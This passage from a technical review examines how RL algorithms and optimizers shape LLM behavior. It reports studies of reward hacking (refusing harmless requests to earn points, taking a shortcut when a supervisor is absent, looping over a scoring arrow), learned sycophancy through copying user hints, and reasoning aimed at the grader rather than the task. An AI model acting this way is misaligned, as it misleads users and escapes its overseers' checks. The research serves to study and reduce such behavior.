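| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0%, 58.2% | 46.8%, 59.0% | 48.9%, 57.7% | 48.6%, 56.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.2%, 27.6% | 29.5%, 28.4% | 27.4%, 27.9% | 29.4%, 29.6% |

SGD performed about as well as AdamW, and most of the gaps are small given that two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. In a longer run of 500 updates on automatically generated tasks, AdamW was slightly ahead, with 64.5% to SGD's 63.0%. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, SGD used 15.7 gigabytes less memory because it doesn't store the two running averages that AdamW keeps.

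Mukherjee and colleagues tried five learning rates for SGD on the 8-billion-parameter model and chose 0.1, but used $10^{-6}$ for AdamW throughout. Because they tuned SGD more than AdamW, the results are good evidence that SGD can work in this setting, but not that it is better than AdamW.

On Qwen3-8B, SGD visibly changed about 0.01% of the weights, compared with 9% for AdamW, though this count also used the fixed threshold of 0.00001. SGD with momentum changed as few weights as plain SGD, while RMSProp changed even more than AdamW. The difference therefore probably comes from the division by $\sqrt{v}$, which enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients and can lift those steps above the rounding threshold.

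### Muon

Muon treats the momentum of a whole weight matrix as one object. A matrix can be broken down into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon makes these strengths roughly equal. If the momentum has strength 3 in one direction and 0.03 in another, the update has about the same strength in both. This can speed up learning in weak directions, but it also amplifies noise. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, cite work attributing Muon's failures with verifiable rewards to this amplification.

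Their own experiments used Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, where models do household tasks through text commands. With a half-billion-parameter model and five random seeds, Muon's success rate late in training averaged 11 percentage points higher than AdamW's under GRPO, and 24 and 11 points higher under two related algorithms. The GRPO gain is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +25 points.

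Muon's updates to the main weight matrices were 3.5 times as large as AdamW's. In a separate comparison, Ruan and colleagues scaled Muon's updates down to slightly below the size of AdamW's. Success late in training was 65.6% with standard Muon, 38.4% with AdamW and 25.5% with the scaled-down Muon. Larger steps therefore account for much of Muon's advantage, although the scaling also changed how the updates were distributed among layers. AdamW could not take equally large steps in this setting, because it lost nearly all its success at learning rates of $5\times10^{-6}$ and above. With a 3-billion-parameter model and one of the related algorithms, tripling AdamW's learning rate from $10^{-6}$ closed most of the gap in learning speed, and both optimizers ended at about 94%.

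### Evidence of changed behavior

There is little evidence that the weight optimizer changes a language model's behavior in reinforcement learning, and not just training speed or memory use. The SGD and Muon experiments measured task performance and properties of the updates, but did not compare traits such as flattery or reward hacking in models that had earned equal reward.

Two of the SGD results hint at how the optimizer might affect a model's answers. On the AIME 2024 problems, the Qwen3-8B model trained using SGD with momentum scored 23.3% with the shorter answer limit and 60.0% with the longer one, while the plain SGD model scored 56.7% and 63.3%. Momentum may have made answers longer, so that more of them were cut off, but with 30 problems and no reported lengths this is only a guess. On coding tasks, a Qwen3-1.7B model trained with SGD beat its AdamW counterpart by 8.7 points with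 one attempt but only 1.6 points with ten. This could mean that SGD made the model more consistent without greatly increasing the range of problems it could solve.

Supervised fine-tuning provides more direct evidence. Ruan and colleagues describe two 2026 studies in which fine-tuning a model with Muon after pretraining it with Adam could worsen the trade-off between learning and forgetting. The effect depended on the learning rate, and keeping the pretraining optimizer gave better results. The choice of optimizer changed the model's behavior in these studies, but the effect may not carry over to training on a model's own answers.

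Evolution strategies replace the whole chain from reward to weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made 30 copies of a model at each step and added different random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to all the weights of each copy. Every copy answered the prompts without random sampling and received a reward, which the method normalized across copies to give $Z_n$. The update then moved the original weights toward the noise that had scored well:

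$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n .
$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, evolution strategies raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 10.0% to 60.5%. PPO reached 20.1% and the better of two GRPO versions reached 32.5%, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO for each model and used the same settings for every evolution-strategies run.

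They also trained models to give concise answers. They report that models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless they added another penalty, while models trained with evolution strategies kept behaving reasonably. They attribute this to evolution strategies optimizing a distribution of solutions, which is harder to exploit than a single one. The method favors weights that still score well after small random changes, so it would disfavor an exploit that needs precisely tuned weights, but not one that survives those changes.

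Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a same-reward comparison of behavior, but it doesn't isolate the weight optimizer, because evolution strategies also change how the model explores and what quantity training increases. A model may also exploit a reward less because training has raised that reward less, so the comparison is informative only between models that score equally well.

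## Do values and misbehavior change with the algorithm?

Training a language model only on whether its final answers to math problems are correct can also change its politeness, brevity and agreement with the user. Each of these is a trait, meaning any measurable property of a model's answers, whether or not it affects the reward. Reward hacking is also a trait, as is overconfidence, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation produced in forecasting models. An equation from evolutionary biology gives the exact change in a trait after any update.

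### The Price equation

Let $s(y)$ be the amount of the trait in answer $y$, for example 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T$ is the average of $s$ over the policy's answers. An update multiplies the probability of each answer by

$$
\omega(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} .
$$

The average of $\omega$ over the old policy's answers is 1, because the new probabilities add up to one. Averaging $s$ over the new policy gives the same result as averaging $\omega s$ over the old one, so

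$$
\Delta T = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s] = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).
$$

In 1970, George Price published an equation for how the average trait of a population changes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a version for reinforcement learning. According to this version, a trait of the text, such as flattery, becomes more common if training tends to multiply the probabilities of answers that have it by larger factors. The equation has a second term for traits whose score can change for the same answer, such as the activity of a feature inside the network. That term is zero for traits of the text, because they don't depend on the model's weights.

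In the equation, the reward affects a trait only through the multiplier $\omega$, and the algorithm determines how rewards become multipliers. In the three-answer example, the answers start with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the first two are correct. The table gives the initial rate at which flattery becomes more or less common if only one of the three answers flatters the user.

| Which answer flatters | Covariance with reward | Natural gradient | Exact gradient |
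| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (correct, common) | +0.18 | +0.18 | +0.079 |
| 2 (correct, rare) | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.002 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.077 |

Under natural gradient ascent, a trait changes at a rate equal to its covariance with reward. Exact gradient ascent can move the trait in the opposite direction, so knowing that a trait is correlated with reward is not enough to predict which way training will move it. If only the second answer flatters, for example, flattery is positively correlated with reward. But the second answer's score rises by 0.03 while the policy's average score rises by 0.048, so that answer's multiplier is below 1 and flattery becomes rarer.

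### An illustration with two prompts

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also reverse the direction in which training pushes a trait. As a hypothetical example, suppose the trait is copying an answer the user suggested. On a hard prompt, the model is right 5% of the time, and 84% of those correct answers copy a correct suggestion. On an easier prompt, it is right 50% of the time, and 32% of its wrong answers copy a wrong suggestion. No other answers copy. The covariance between copying and reward is then +0.04 on the hard prompt and −0.08 on the easier one.

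If an algorithm multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta A}$ and rescales, where $A$ is the advantage and $\eta$ is small, the multiplier is approximately $1+\eta A$. Copying therefore changes by about $\eta\operatorname{Cov}(A,s)$ on each prompt. Without the division, this change is $\eta$ times the covariance between $s$ and the reward. With the division and very large groups, that amount is divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The square root is 0.218 on the hard prompt and 0.5 on the easier one.

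| Advantage | Hard prompt | Easier prompt | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No division | $+0.040\eta$ | $-0.080\eta$ | $-0.020\eta$ |
| Division, groups of 8 | $+0.099\eta$ | $-0.148\eta$ | $-0.025\eta$ |
| Division, groups of 64 | $+0.173\eta$ | $-0.159\eta$ | $+0.007\eta$ |
| Division, very large groups | $+0.183\eta$ | $-0.160\eta$ | $+0.012\eta$ |

With the same reward, prompts and starting model, training without the division makes the model copy less, while training with the division and very large groups makes it copy more. The reversal needs large groups because a small group limits how much extra weight a hard prompt can get. With eight answers per prompt, copying falls either way. A reversal also requires the trait to have opposite relations to reward on easy and hard prompts.

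### Trait hitchhiking

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if training changes how common it is even though the reward doesn't target it. They first simulated a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which set its chance of earning a reward, and a trait that was correlated with quality but had no influence on reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

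They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The prompt included a hint such as "My guess is B." The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 for anything else, whatever the hint. Hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a control condition had no hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates with different random seeds.

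To measure sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, Soubki and colleagues gave the model each of 512 test questions with two different wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested a different wrong one. The score is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

Two of the three models trained with 90% accurate hints ended up following almost every wrong hint, as did two of the three trained at 75% accuracy and one of the three at 50%. The effect stayed near zero when hints were less than 50% accurate or when there were no hints.

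A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying hints beats guessing only when the hints are right more often than that. The results fit this threshold. They also suggest that "hitchhiking" is a slightly misleading name for this case, because copying a hint earned reward directly, while the trait in the simulation merely accompanied quality. By the end of training, the sycophantic models had learned to copy hints, which earned less reward than doing the arithmetic would have. Copying every hint earns an average of 0.75 when hints are 75% accurate, whereas the control models learned to answer 99% of the test questions correctly when there was no hint.

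Every run in this experiment used the same algorithm, with advantages divided by the standard deviation, the AdamW optimizer, no clipping and no KL penalty. Runs within a condition differed only in their random seed, and that alone could determine whether a model copied nearly every wrong hint. Someone who trained one model with GRPO and another with RLOO on these questions could easily mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of the algorithm.

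The estimates from the Price equation, averaged over seeds, came within 0.016 of the measured changes in sycophancy. The equation is an identity that holds for any update, so a close match is unsurprising. Calculating $\omega$ also requires the weights after the update, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge. The match does show that about a thousand sampled answers per update are enough to estimate the covariance in a real language model.

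The same method worked for traits inside a network. The experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic word problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity, keeping the layers that compute those features frozen. Features that correlated positively with correct answers before training mostly became more active, and negatively correlated features mostly became less active. Most of this change happened by the third to fifth update, although accuracy continued to improve after that. Checking for side effects only at the end of training would therefore not have shown when they arose.

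### Finding the source of a change

The Price equation gives a single total for each update, without separating the causes behind it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers now rely mostly on verbal arguments to explain why misaligned traits spread. The framework is meant to give them quantities they can compare and test, so that developers can address the cause. The paper, whose authors come from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tests the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

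One could isolate the algorithm's effect by applying the Price equation to two updates, one with GRPO and one with RLOO, that start from the same checkpoint and use the same answers and rewards. Any difference between the two covariances would have to come from the algorithm. Park and colleagues did something similar when they compared clipping bounds over a single update. The test takes little enough compute to repeat at many checkpoints and for many traits, but it can't show whether small differences add up or cancel over a whole run.

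The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tries to predict, before reinforcement learning begins, how a model's behavior will change. The model's behaviors after supervised fine-tuning were informative about the final model, but their frequency could change dramatically. Combining a behavior's starting frequency with its selective advantage improved the predictions. Selective advantage is the number of within-group standard deviations by which a behavior's rewards exceed those of the alternatives. The report compares predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs.

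Under GRPO, according to the report, a behavior found in a share $\pi$ of answers gains

$$
\kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar A
$$

in log-weight per batch, where $\bar A$ is its average advantage and $\kappa\eta$ is one constant for the whole training recipe. This is the exact-gradient rule from the three-answer example, with a behavior in place of an answer. Since all the details of the recipe go into the constant, the formula can forecast what one algorithm will do with different rewards, but it isn't designed to compare algorithms.

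### How fast a rare exploit spreads

The factor $\pi$ matters for reward hacking because an exploit is often rare at first. Suppose a model can either solve a task honestly or use an exploit that earns one more point, and each option has its own adjustable score. Under natural gradient ascent, the log-odds of the exploit rise at a constant rate of 1, however rare it is. Under exact gradient ascent, they rise at the rate $2\pi(1-\pi)$, which is close to zero for a rare exploit. In very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes the rate to $2\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$. The table gives the training time until half of all answers use the exploit.

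| Exploit's starting share | Exact gradient | Exact gradient with division | Natural gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 54 | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 32 | 6.9 |

The units depend on the learning rate, so comparisons within a column are more useful than comparisons between columns. Making the exploit 100 times rarer at the start delays it by a factor of 76 under exact gradient ascent, 12 with the division and 3 under natural gradient ascent. All three rules eventually produce the exploit in nearly every answer, but a run that stops after a fixed number of updates might end before that point under one rule and after it under another.

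Exploits can spread less or more in real models than in this calculation. An exploit that no sampled answer contains can't spread at all, and a weight change that teaches the model to exploit one task may also teach it to exploit others.

### Changing the algorithm under a bad reward

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three algorithms on a deliberately flawed reward. Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images, were trained on a mix of harmless and risky requests. An answer earned 5 points if it was exactly "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 point if it merely contained "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 otherwise. Long answers lost points. The reward did not depend on whether the request was harmless.

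A much larger model judged which answers showed reward hacking, such as refusing a harmless request. The hacking rate was 48–53% for GRPO and 67–68% for RLOO across models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For DAPO, it fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion. Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO is the safest choice when a reward may be unreliable, and they recommend avoiding RLOO.

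GRPO hacked the reward much less than RLOO, but this doesn't show that GRPO is less prone to hacking. The best possible policy under this reward gives the same refusal to every request, so an algorithm that hacks less has also optimized less. In the 2-billion-parameter runs, reward rose fastest under RLOO and slowest under GRPO. GRPO may have been progressing toward the same policy more slowly, which would be a disadvantage with a good reward. Comparing the two at equal reward would settle this.

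The KL penalty could also explain some of the gap. When some of the answers in a group of eight contain the exact refusal and the rest earn −1, the standard deviation of the rewards is between 2 and 3. Only GRPO divides the rewards by this standard deviation. Both algorithms used $\beta = 0.04$, so in these groups the penalty was two to three times as strong relative to the reward under GRPO. Yao and colleagues also included the penalty in the reward only for RLOO.

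Their explanation for DAPO has a similar problem, because they credit its separate clipping bounds but list a single clipping range of 0.2 in their settings. In these runs, DAPO seems to have differed from GRPO mainly in averaging the loss over all tokens, and it isn't obvious why that should help only larger models. They don't report how much results vary between seeds, so chance could explain part of the difference.

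*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found that models learned to exploit a loophole in their training tasks under both RLOO, which the main experiments used, and GRPO. It detected this hacking with the TRACE score, which is high when a model needs little reasoning to earn its reward, because that suggests a shortcut. With RLOO, the score rose as the model began to use the loophole. With GRPO, tested on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the score also rose sharply, along with the reward, but it fell in the control model, which did not hack. The paper was testing the detector, so it doesn't compare how soon or how often the two algorithms led to hacking.

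### Clipping and wordiness

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, changed less between runs. Their method, CFPO, replaces the clipped term in the loss with

$$
\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho-1)^2,
$$

where $\rho$ is the probability ratio. For a token in a good answer and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the upward push has half its full strength at a ratio of 1.1 and disappears at 1.2. Beyond 1.2, the term pushes the token's probability back down, whereas ordinary clipping would leave it alone.

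One experiment compared clipping with CFPO by training Llama-3-8B from the same starting model, with the same learned reward model and prompts. Both runs used RLOO to compute advantages, and both were repeated without a KL penalty. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

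| | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled | Difference | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 3.5% | 5.2% | −1.7 | 59.6% |
| RLOO with clipping | 18.2% | 7.3% | 10.9 | 47.0% |
| RLOO with clipping, no KL penalty | 16.4% | 8.2% | 8.2 | 44.1% |
| CFPO | 17.1% | 11.3% | 5.8 | 55.6% |
| CFPO, no KL penalty | 16.1% | 11.6% | 4.5 | 54.2% |

The model trained with clipping and the one trained with CFPO, which doesn't clip, had similar raw win rates, but much more of the clipped model's success came from longer answers. The CFPO model also kept more of its ability to follow instructions. Its scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by 4–5% after training, compared with 12–16% for the clipped model.

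This is the best evidence here that an algorithm can change how far a model exploits a flaw in a fixed reward. The two losses differ in one term, and the same pattern appears with and without the KL penalty. Removing the penalty changed the length-controlled score by less than one point, while replacing clipping raised it by more than three. The penalty was compared only with no penalty, so these results don't show what a stronger one would do.

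The evidence is still indirect. The difference between two win rates is a rough measure of wordiness, and the results have no error bars. CFPO also weakens updates before they reach the clipping bound, which slows the early growth of reward in Çağatan and colleagues' reasoning experiments. If it also slowed reward growth here, part of its advantage may come from optimizing the flawed reward less. The similar raw win rates count somewhat against this explanation, but they are not the reward the models were trained on.

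### Limiting where updates can go

Two other methods try to prevent hacking by restricting how the weights change. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first gave a model a little supervised training on clean data and recorded the main directions in which its weight matrices moved. During reinforcement learning, they removed every part of the gradient outside those directions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems with a loophole in the prompt and measured its true reward on problems without the loophole.

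| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One clean direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Ten clean directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularization penalizes large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights that still perform well after small changes. Both slowed the collapse but did not stop it. Restricting the direction kept the true reward stable through two passes, but Deng and colleagues claim only that it delays hacking. With five or ten clean directions, the models resisted hacking for about 200 training steps, and with one direction, hacking had not taken over after 400. All the runs used the same training reward, so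 the way the optimizer turned that reward into weight changes determined whether the model could still solve the problems after two passes.

But the clean directions came from extra supervised data, which contains information about honest solutions that the other methods didn't have. The highest true rewards were also close, so stopping the ordinary run in time would have produced a model almost as good as the best restricted one. The experiment covers one small model, and Deng and colleagues present it as preliminary.

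They also argue that drifting away from a stable direction is a more fundamental cause of reward hacking than a bad reward. The main direction of the weight changes was less consistent in a run with hacking than in a run without it. But this may be a symptom of hacking, since we would expect a model that switches from solving problems to using a loophole to change direction anyway.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) use a monitor to flag hacks during training. Their method, GRAFT, sends the weight updates from flagged answers into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could remove even hacks that the monitor didn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. The more obvious approach is to subtract points from flagged answers. By the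 Price equation, this selects against hacks that the monitor catches, but hacks it misses still earn high reward and can continue to spread.

A plausible explanation is that detected and undetected hacks rely on some of the same computations, which the model learns to keep in the deleted part. GRAFT doesn't compare two algorithms under the same reward, because the alternative adds a penalty to the reward. But it suggests that the same information about bad behavior can have different effects depending on whether a developer puts it into the reward or the update.

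### Is reward hacking structural?

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, argue that reward hacking is a structural result of optimizing an imperfect reward with a capable model and does not depend on particular training choices. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid games designed in 2017 to test safety. Each game has an observed reward, which the model trains on, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted.

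In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a square that brings a punishment only when a supervisor is present. The hidden reward counts the punishment whether or not the supervisor is there. The models learned to take the shortcut under both GRPO and GiGPO, a related algorithm that also compares individual moves made from the same position. An entropy bonus of 0.01 made no difference, and one of 0.1 made the models incoherent. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed their learning to take the shortcut.

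That outcome is unsurprising, because the shortcut earns more observed reward whenever the supervisor is away. Any algorithm that maximizes this reward will teach the model to take the shortcut, so this game supports the structural view.

Boat Race is more informative about algorithms. The boat is meant to complete laps, and it earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. The trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to move back and forth over one arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model not trained on the game, completed laps and earned 24.07 observed and 48.42 hidden. Training used the observed reward, which was almost the same for both strategies, so the algorithm and the starting model could determine which one a model learns.

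Çağatan and Zhao's explanation fits this reading better than it fits their conclusion. They describe an exploration failure in which the model finds the back-and-forth strategy immediately and never samples a full lap. How much a model explores depends on its starting probabilities and on the algorithm. They report the comparison with GiGPO for only two games, Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation, and in Island Navigation the two rewards are identical. Like GRPO, GiGPO learns from the model's own attempts and compares them within a group, so comparing the two is a weak test of whether algorithms differ.

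Calling reward hacking "structural" could mean two things. If the reward ranks the hack above the intended behavior, better optimization makes hacking worse, and an algorithm can only delay the hack or keep the model from finding it. If the reward scores the two about equally, an algorithm can steer the model toward either one without giving up much reward. The wordiness results may fall between these cases, since CFPO achieved about the same raw win rate with less reliance on length.

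### From behavior to values

All of these experiments measure behavior. A model's values are harder to define, but the part that matters for safety is what the model tends to pursue when circumstances change. Two models may give the same answers throughout training, one by working out what the user needs and the other by working out what the grader checks. They would behave differently once the grader was gone or could be fooled. So a change in behavior on the training task is weak evidence of a change in values, and values may change even if that behavior stays the same.

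Soubki and colleagues' test goes slightly further than the others because it separates copying a hint from answering correctly. The training hints were 90% accurate, so copying them usually gave the right answer. The models that failed when the test gave wrong hints had learned to follow hints instead of finding the answer. But the test questions were otherwise similar to the training questions, so the result doesn't show whether those models had become more deferential to users in general.

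Brown and Young (2026) use a stronger test in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. To study how training history affects goals, they trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks, then inferred the agents' goals from their choices in more than 250 environments unlike those used in training. The same design could test whether the optimizer affects goals if researchers kept the sequence of tasks fixed and changed the algorithm.

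The behavioral selection model is a theoretical account of which motives training favors, where a motive is a pattern in a model's computation that helps predict its decisions. On this account, training favors a motive to the extent that the behavior it produces causes training to reinforce that motive. The motive's initial likelihood also matters, like a prior in Bayes' rule. Reward-seeking, in which a model tries to score well for its own sake, tends to be reinforced because it leads to high-scoring behavior on any task where the model can work out what scores well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motives with this advantage, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

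The update rule could also affect which motive is stronger when training stops. Suppose the two correct answers in the three-answer example are lines of reasoning that reach the same result, and that the more common one is about the task and the rarer one is about the grader. Exact gradient ascent makes reasoning about the grader relatively rarer still, at first even if that reasoning earns slightly more reward. Natural gradient ascent doesn't make it relatively rarer in either case. The effect on motives is inferred from a model with only three adjustable numbers, so it isn't a forecast for a real language model.

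*Physics of RL* uses another toy model to study when reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate habits that score well without reasoning about reward. More diverse training makes this more likely, and enough added diversity can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rarer. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when diversity and starting probability are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Diversity probably helps because reward-seeking can earn reward on every task, while a specialized habit earns it on only some. The position of the boundary should depend on the update rule, because a low starting probability is a much greater disadvantage under exact gradient ascent than under natural gradient ascent.

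These arguments apply most directly when a motive is visible in the model's reasoning, because different motives then produce different text, and training can make one version more likely than the other. If two motives lead to the same text on every training prompt, no reward can distinguish them, and neither can a trait score based on that text. The weight optimizer might still favor one, because it determines which of many possible weight changes produces that text. Testing this would require two models that match in reward and behavior on the training tasks, and situations in which their motives would lead to different choices.

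## How large the algorithm's effect is beside the reward and the starting model

A skeptic can accept that algorithms have hidden objectives and implicit biases and still expect the choice of algorithm to make little practical difference. Every algorithm in common use makes rewarded answers more likely and learns from answers the current model already gives. If all are stable, well tuned and given enough computation, they should reach about the same accuracy. Published comparisons differ on which algorithm performs best, while a larger model or a better checker can add tens of percentage points to accuracy.

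### Speed and ceiling in the scaling study

The best evidence for this view comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems with a verifiable reward. For each change to the algorithm, they asked whether it made training faster or raised the level that training finally reached. To separate the two, they fitted a curve to each run:

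$$
R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}} .
$$

$R$ is the share of correct answers after computation $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting value of $R$. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Khatri and colleagues collected data points every 100 training steps by testing on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when training is less regular, out of the fits. In the main comparisons, they fitted the first 8,000 GPU-hours and checked the prediction against the next 8,000. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so they treated differences below 0.02 as noise.

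That recipe, ScaleRL, combines the best choices from their earlier tests, including the CISPO loss. They then reverted one component at a time to its original setting. One run used DAPO's loss, another divided by each group's standard deviation instead of the whole batch's, and another averaged the loss within each answer. The ceilings all matched within the margin of error, and the changes mainly affected speed. With DAPO's loss, for example, $B$ was 1.77 instead of 2.01.

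In the earlier tests, by contrast, which started from a GRPO-like baseline, replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO raised the ceiling by a large margin. Using 32-bit numbers in the network's last layer also raised it, from 0.52 to 0.61. The program that writes answers and the program that trains the model compute slightly different token probabilities, which distorts the probability ratio, and the extra precision reduced this mismatch. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter model to the much larger Llama-4 Scout raised ScaleRL's ceiling about as much as the precision change did, from 0.61 to 0.71. DAPO's upper clipping bound also affected the ceiling, but dividing by the group's standard deviation, by the batch's, or by neither gave similar results.

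The skeptic is right about a recipe that is already robust, where the other components can make up for the loss of any one. That doesn't mean all of them could be removed at once. A GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers reached the length limit.

The fitted curves also show how short runs can mislead. ScaleRL had a ceiling of 0.61 and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 2,542 GPU-hours with batches of 768 answers, and a ceiling of 0.645 and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 10,909 GPU-hours with batches of 2,048 prompts. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the curves put the first run at 70% of its eventual gain and the second at 15%, so anyone who stopped there would choose the setting with the lower ceiling.

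Ceilings estimated from short runs are uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more computation than most projects use. In its experiments, predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the computation used to fit them, but predictions for coding and planning varied more.

### Small head-to-head comparisons

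*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* trained one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic puzzles and tested it on four other benchmarks. The DAPO runs omitted the step that resamples groups whose answers all earn the same reward.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
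| MATH, competition problems | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the choice of problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points. The half-point gap between PPO and GRPO is therefore too small to show which is better, and DAPO's lead is only suggestive without repeated runs. Test settings also matter a lot. In the same paper, raising a different model's output limit from 2,500 to 8,192 tokens increased its GSM8K score from 60.3% to 67.8%.

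In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) varied the algorithm, the reward and the starting conditions with a single model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2. This makes the study unusually useful for comparing their effects, although the model is very small and most runs lasted only 80 steps. Hou tested four variants of GRPO on GSM8K problems. The variants differed in whether they subtracted the group's mean and in what they divided the advantages by. All four replaced the length divisor with a constant. Their accuracy, averaged over two seeds, ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%.

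Hou describes these differences as within seed noise, but they look somewhat larger than that. Two runs of the same variant differed by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Even if 1.8 were typical, four equally good variants would span only about 2.3 points on average, and the observed span was 4.0. Two seeds per variant are too few to be confident about this.

Other choices in the same experiments mattered much more. Final accuracy ranged from 37.2% to 52.6% across three learning rates. Training on a batch for 32 updates without clipping the ratio lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.3 points, a loss that GRPO's ordinary clip prevented. The model still improved nearly as much as usual, though, when the checker was wrong 10% of the time. Test accuracy was 18.3% before training. It rose to 44.4% with a reward that checked correctness, but only to 26.0% and 22.5% in two runs with a reward that checked only the answer's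 format.

The prompt had the largest effect. With three worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 18.3% of problems correctly before training and reached 52.6% on the validation problems afterward. With the question alone, it began at 0.23% and reached only 8.9% with one seed and 1.3% with the other. At the initial rate of 0.23%, a batch of 256 answers contained about 0.6 correct ones on average, so GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. The starting weights were identical, but the different prompts produced different starting policies.

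*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) made a broader comparison, with about 240 runs of Qwen2.5 models. None of 19 variants of DPO did significantly better than the original over five seeds, and one, SimPO, scored 11.5 points lower. Li concludes that model size changes GSM8K scores by about 50 points and the loss function changes them by about 1.

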